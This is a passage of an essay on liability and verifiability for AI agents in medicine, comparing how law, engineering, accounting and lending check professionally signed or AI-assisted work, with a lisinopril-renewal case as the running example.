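If half the patients claim and a quarter of those can prove fault, the company expects to pay $625,000 a year, so it leaves the check out. Under strict liability, w, the share of claims that succeed, might rise to 90 per cent. That would raise the expected cost to $2.25 million, and adding the check would save money. The company could decide this without knowing which part of the model was at fault, as long as it knew that the check worked.

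Strict liability puts much less financial pressure on a company when few injured patients file claims. In *Relation Between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991), Localio and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. With c at 2 per cent and w at 90 per cent, the company in the example would expect to pay only $90,000 a year. Claims over a renewal agent's errors may be even rarer, because a family that loses someone to a sudden heart problem has little reason to suspect a refill from five weeks earlier.

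Insurance can weaken the incentive further. If every renewal company pays the same premium, one that adds the safety check bears its cost but shares the savings with its competitors. An insurer that reads the logs could charge less for agents that always retrieve a potassium result, or refuse to cover those that don't. It would need only a reliable record of the agents' actions and the patients' outcomes, not an account of the model's reasoning.

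A legislature could also raise the number of claims by requiring companies to tell patients about faults they discover. After the lisinopril case, the clinic could write to every patient whose drug the agent had renewed without requesting laboratory results. Some would learn why they had been ill, and others could have their potassium tested before they became ill.

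## How do law, engineering, accounting and lending handle the same problem?

Lawyers, engineers and accountants also sign work that software now helps to produce, and lenders have to explain decisions that software helps to make. These fields differ in how much of the finished work a second person can check without knowing the reasoning behind it. A court clerk can look up a citation in a minute, but a pharmacist who reads "recent labs reviewed, no contraindication" can't do the same because the note names no specific lab or result.

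### The lawyer's signature

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every motion or other paper filed in a US federal civil case. Whoever presents the paper certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A judge can penalise someone who skipped the inquiry even if they sincerely believed what the paper said. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without thinking about what the signature means.

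A checker can sometimes show that a claim is wrong without learning how someone arrived at it, as a 1991 U.S. Supreme Court case illustrates. Business Guides, a publisher of trade directories, planted false entries in its own directory to catch copyists, then accused a competitor of copying ten of them. A judge's law clerk spent an hour checking the competitor's ten entries and found that nine contained nothing false. The Court upheld sanctions against Business Guides for signing court papers without a reasonable inquiry. The rule then required sanctions, but it now leaves them to the judge.

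Citations invented by AI are just as easy to expose. The American Bar Association's main guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512 of 2024, requires law firm managers to set clear policies on its use. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Courts have been stricter about citations. In *Farris*, a 2026 case discussed in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Sixth Circuit held that the duty to verify them applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". The lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, although those tools are now old. It also describes a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

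Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit expects lawyers to confirm that each case they cite exists and that it supports the point they cite it for. Software can check whether a case exists, but somebody has to read it to check whether it supports the point. Two lawyers may disagree about what the case stands for, but both can work from the same public text.

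Much of a lawyer's work leaves no such text to compare. For example, nobody can look up whether a client should have settled. In May 2026, the State Bar of California's ethics committee asked the bar's trustees to approve new guidance that addresses this kind of work separately. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, explain that a lawyer who gives an agent more autonomy takes on a stronger duty to oversee it. The proposed guidance would require lawyers to keep control of strategy and to review and approve every document before it goes to a court. Oregon's bar allows agents to interview prospective clients, with conditions, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026).

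### Sanctions for invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes any decision in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. Many cases ended with a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

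Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the US entries in October. Of 1,492 cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases listed a professional sanction. Another field listed payments in 158 cases. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, but these amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

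The number of cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. But the latest figures will probably rise as more cases are found. The total grew by 150 between Vaquill's count and Robert's article, and the fourth quarter had only 117 cases, so at least 33 of the additions must date from earlier quarters. No one knows how many invented citations courts have missed.

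Law is unusually good at catching fake cases because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for them. But sometimes nobody checks, even though anyone could. Charlotin's entry for *Payne v. State*, a Georgia case, lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on hallucinated material. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order, and the penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court.

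Once somebody finds a fake citation, a court or tribunal can question the person who used it, and the answers affect the penalty. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had used AI to draft much of a brief, hadn't verified it, and wasn't forthcoming when the court asked her to explain. The court said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more open. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that a foreign lawyer in England was struck off after using misleading AI-generated quotations and citations while defending himself before a disciplinary tribunal.

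### Garfield

England also has a law firm built around AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025 to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. A client uploads invoices and contracts, and the system drafts letters and court documents and guides the client through each stage.

The SRA authorised a firm rather than the software. The firm's named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The system may not propose case law, because of the risk of hallucination, and it takes no step until the client approves it. The firm also promised closer supervision of claims during the launch. Client approval keeps the client in control of the case, but a freelancer chasing an invoice can't be expected to notice a legal error, so protection against mistakes comes mainly from the solicitors.

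Garfield's early record is modest but encouraging. Clients have started more than 600 claims, and Garfield has recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year, according to its own figures in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. That averages about £830 per claim started, although some claims must still be open. The figures don't show how many claims failed or how often a solicitor had to correct the system.

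*First litigation win for AI law firm* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that the firm won its first court case in June 2026, securing £7,000 in unpaid fees for a freelance HR consultant. The firm's AI system prepared the claim, answered a counterclaim and drafted four witness statements. A human barrister argued the case, which depended on the terms of an oral agreement. The case tested the AI's documents because the other side could challenge them and a judge ruled on the outcome. A prescription renewal is not tested this way unless something goes wrong.

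### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a seal on the final drawings for a bridge or a public building. The seal signifies that the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work, which state licensing laws typically define as direct control and personal supervision. Another engineer can recheck much of what the seal covers. For a beam that rests on supports at both ends and carries an even load, the greatest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be, is

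$$M = \frac{wL^2}{8}$$

where w is the load per metre and L is the length. A six-metre beam carrying 7.2 kilonewtons per metre of office furniture and people has a bending moment of 32.4 kilonewton-metres. The answer is the same whether an engineer or an AI system worked it out.

The right load depends on what the room is for, which isn't part of the formula. Library shelves can weigh about three times as much as the load engineers usually allow for an office, which would raise the bending moment to 97.2. If the designer assumed an office but the client wanted a library, a flawless calculation could still lead to a dangerously weak floor. A reviewer can catch this before anyone pours concrete, because drawings normally state the loads the designer assumed.

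Even so, a correct drawing isn't enough. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer who took no part in developing the design, and only reviewed documents after someone else had prepared them, was not in responsible charge. Licensing boards punish engineers for "plan stamping", or sealing work they didn't direct.

The society's ethics board applied this principle to AI in Case 24-02, a hypothetical about an engineer who used one AI tool to draft a report and another to produce design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but reviewed the designs only at a high level, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the designs, though it did not object to the use of the tools. By that reasoning, an engineer would struggle to justify sealing the plans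 for a building that an agent had designed from start to finish, however carefully they checked the drawings afterwards. The physician who approves one renewal a minute is in much the same position as an engineer who seals plans without having directed the work.

### Working papers in accounting

An accountant's audit is harder to recheck from the published opinion, which contains almost none of the evidence. A reviewer can instead repeat the work from the working papers, which an experienced outsider must be able to follow. If an auditor compared 60 invoices with delivery records, the papers must identify those invoices so that the reviewer can compare the same 60 again. For significant matters, the papers must also give the basis for the auditor's conclusions.

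AI tools complicate this kind of review. Suppose a tool scans two million accounting entries and flags 300 as suspicious. A reviewer can recheck all 300, but that won't show whether the tool missed any others. A reviewer with the same tool and data could plant some false entries and see whether the tool flags them.

Regulators have begun to address such tools. Under amended US standards, auditors who use software to pick out unusual items must investigate them and consider whether they point to errors in the accounts or weak controls. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits, which covers documentation and includes an example of a tool that helps choose accounting entries for testing. Its accompanying review of the largest firms found that they generally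 weren't monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. A firm could therefore document its use of a tool thoroughly without knowing whether the tool had improved its audits.

Accountants also have to judge things that nobody can yet confirm, such as how many of a bank's borrowers will default. Auditing standards deal with this partly by having auditors compare the previous year's significant estimates with what happened later and check whether the errors tend to favor management. One wrong estimate proves little, but if the bank has underestimated its losses every year, the auditor has good reason to doubt the next figure.

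### Reasons for refusing credit

Lending law comes closest to demanding the real reasons for a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender breaks this rule by giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. But under the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" can be enough if the lender considered income.

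This rule still applies. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from a standard checklist unless those reasons were accurate. The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025. But Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, point out that the requirement comes from Regulation B itself, and that amendments in force since 21 July 2026 left it unchanged. Lenders now have less official help in meeting it. The main US guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

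Guda and colleagues describe a group of agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. One agent coordinated four others, which examined identity documents, retrieved credit records, and worked out which payment rules and extra identity checks applied. Engineers could use the logs of the agents' tool calls to fix faults. But the logged calls didn't include the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a refusal couldn't reliably find the calls that led to it. The lisinopril log would have the same problem if the clinic removed "patient 4471" from every row and mixed the rows with those of 300 other patients.

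The remedy was to make every tool call carry the case number, which meant changing and retesting every tool. The system also began recording which version of a policy each agent had used. Guda and colleagues draw on this experience to propose a fuller design, in which a program tries to rebuild the evidence for each decision before the decision takes effect. If anything is missing, the program sends the case to a person. They prove that this check passes only when the record meets five conditions, including that the tools were permitted and the policy was current and approved. The proof assumes that no agent can bypass the log when it uses a tool.

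About four in five cases finished the same day, compared with a median of two to three days before. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before. The older process was hard to audit too, because reviewers' unstructured notes didn't always show why they had rejected an applicant. Guda and colleagues work for a consulting company, and the deployment's records are confidential, so outsiders can't verify these results.

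One of the failures would have happened even with a complete record. The lender's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents kept applying the old policy while the new one waited for human approval. Internal auditors discovered the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that a decision may be wrong even if an auditor can reconstruct everything from the record.

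The reasons an agent reports for refusing a loan may also be wrong. If the agent was given an applicant's income, debts and employment history and reported "income" as the reason, the lender would need a counterfactual test, rerunning the application with a higher income, to find out whether that was accurate. The lender may never learn whether the refusal was right, because an applicant who gets no loan has no chance to repay it.

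### What medicine can borrow

| Field | What a second person can recheck | What is much harder to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether a case exists and supports the point | Whether the client should have settled |
| Engineering | Calculations and stated loads | Whether the designer foresaw how people would use the building |
| Accounting | Invoices, sums, samples | Estimates of future losses |
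| Lending | Which data the lender used | Whether the applicant would have repaid |
| Medicine | Whether a test result exists and what it was | Whether the treatment was right for this patient |

Legal citation is the easiest practice to copy. The agent would have to cite a particular result in its note, with the date and reference number, as a lawyer cites a case in a brief, rather than write "recent labs reviewed". A pharmacist or the next physician could open the result, and software could reject any note whose reference did not match a record. The lisinopril agent would have had to cite the potassium of 5.9 mmol/L, invent a reference that would fail when looked up, or state that it had none.

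Medicine could borrow two more practices from lending. The first is a single case number shared by the clinic, the vendor and the pharmacy, which would let an investigator assemble the evidence about one renewal without guessing which entries belong together. The second is a list of the factors considered, sent to the patient. Credit law requires reasons only for refusals, but the lisinopril error was an approval, so a medical version would have to cover approvals too. If software compiled the list from the action log, it might read: "This renewal considered your blood pressure, medicines and allergies. It did not consider any laboratory results." A patient who had had a blood test three weeks earlier would have as strong a motive to check the list as an opposing lawyer has, and might well object.

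Responsible charge is harder to apply to individual renewals, because a physician who personally directed every one would leave the agent with little to do. It fits the renewal protocol better. A medical director could honestly seal the protocol if they had helped design it, chosen the required tests and tried the agent on difficult cases, but not if they had only signed a finished protocol from the vendor.

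The accountants' look-back would help with decisions that nobody can verify when they are made. A clinic could take the patients whose lisinopril the agent renewed in January, collect their potassium results from the following months, and check whether the agent renewed too readily for a particular group, such as people with weak kidneys. The comparison would leave out patients who never had another test.

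None of these devices can show whether a difficult clinical decision was right. Suppose a patient with heart failure has a potassium of 5.3. Lisinopril helps the heart but could raise the potassium further. Say renewing the prescription carries a 2 per cent risk of a dangerous potassium level, and stopping it carries a 4 per cent risk of an equally serious heart problem. Renewing is the better choice, yet it will harm one in 50 of these patients. If the risks were reversed, renewing would be a mistake, but 96 per cent of patients would still avoid a dangerous potassium level. The outcome for one patient therefore can't show whether the decision was sound. A second physician could check the potassium reading in seconds, but to judge the decision they would need to review the patient's history and weigh the same risks themselves.
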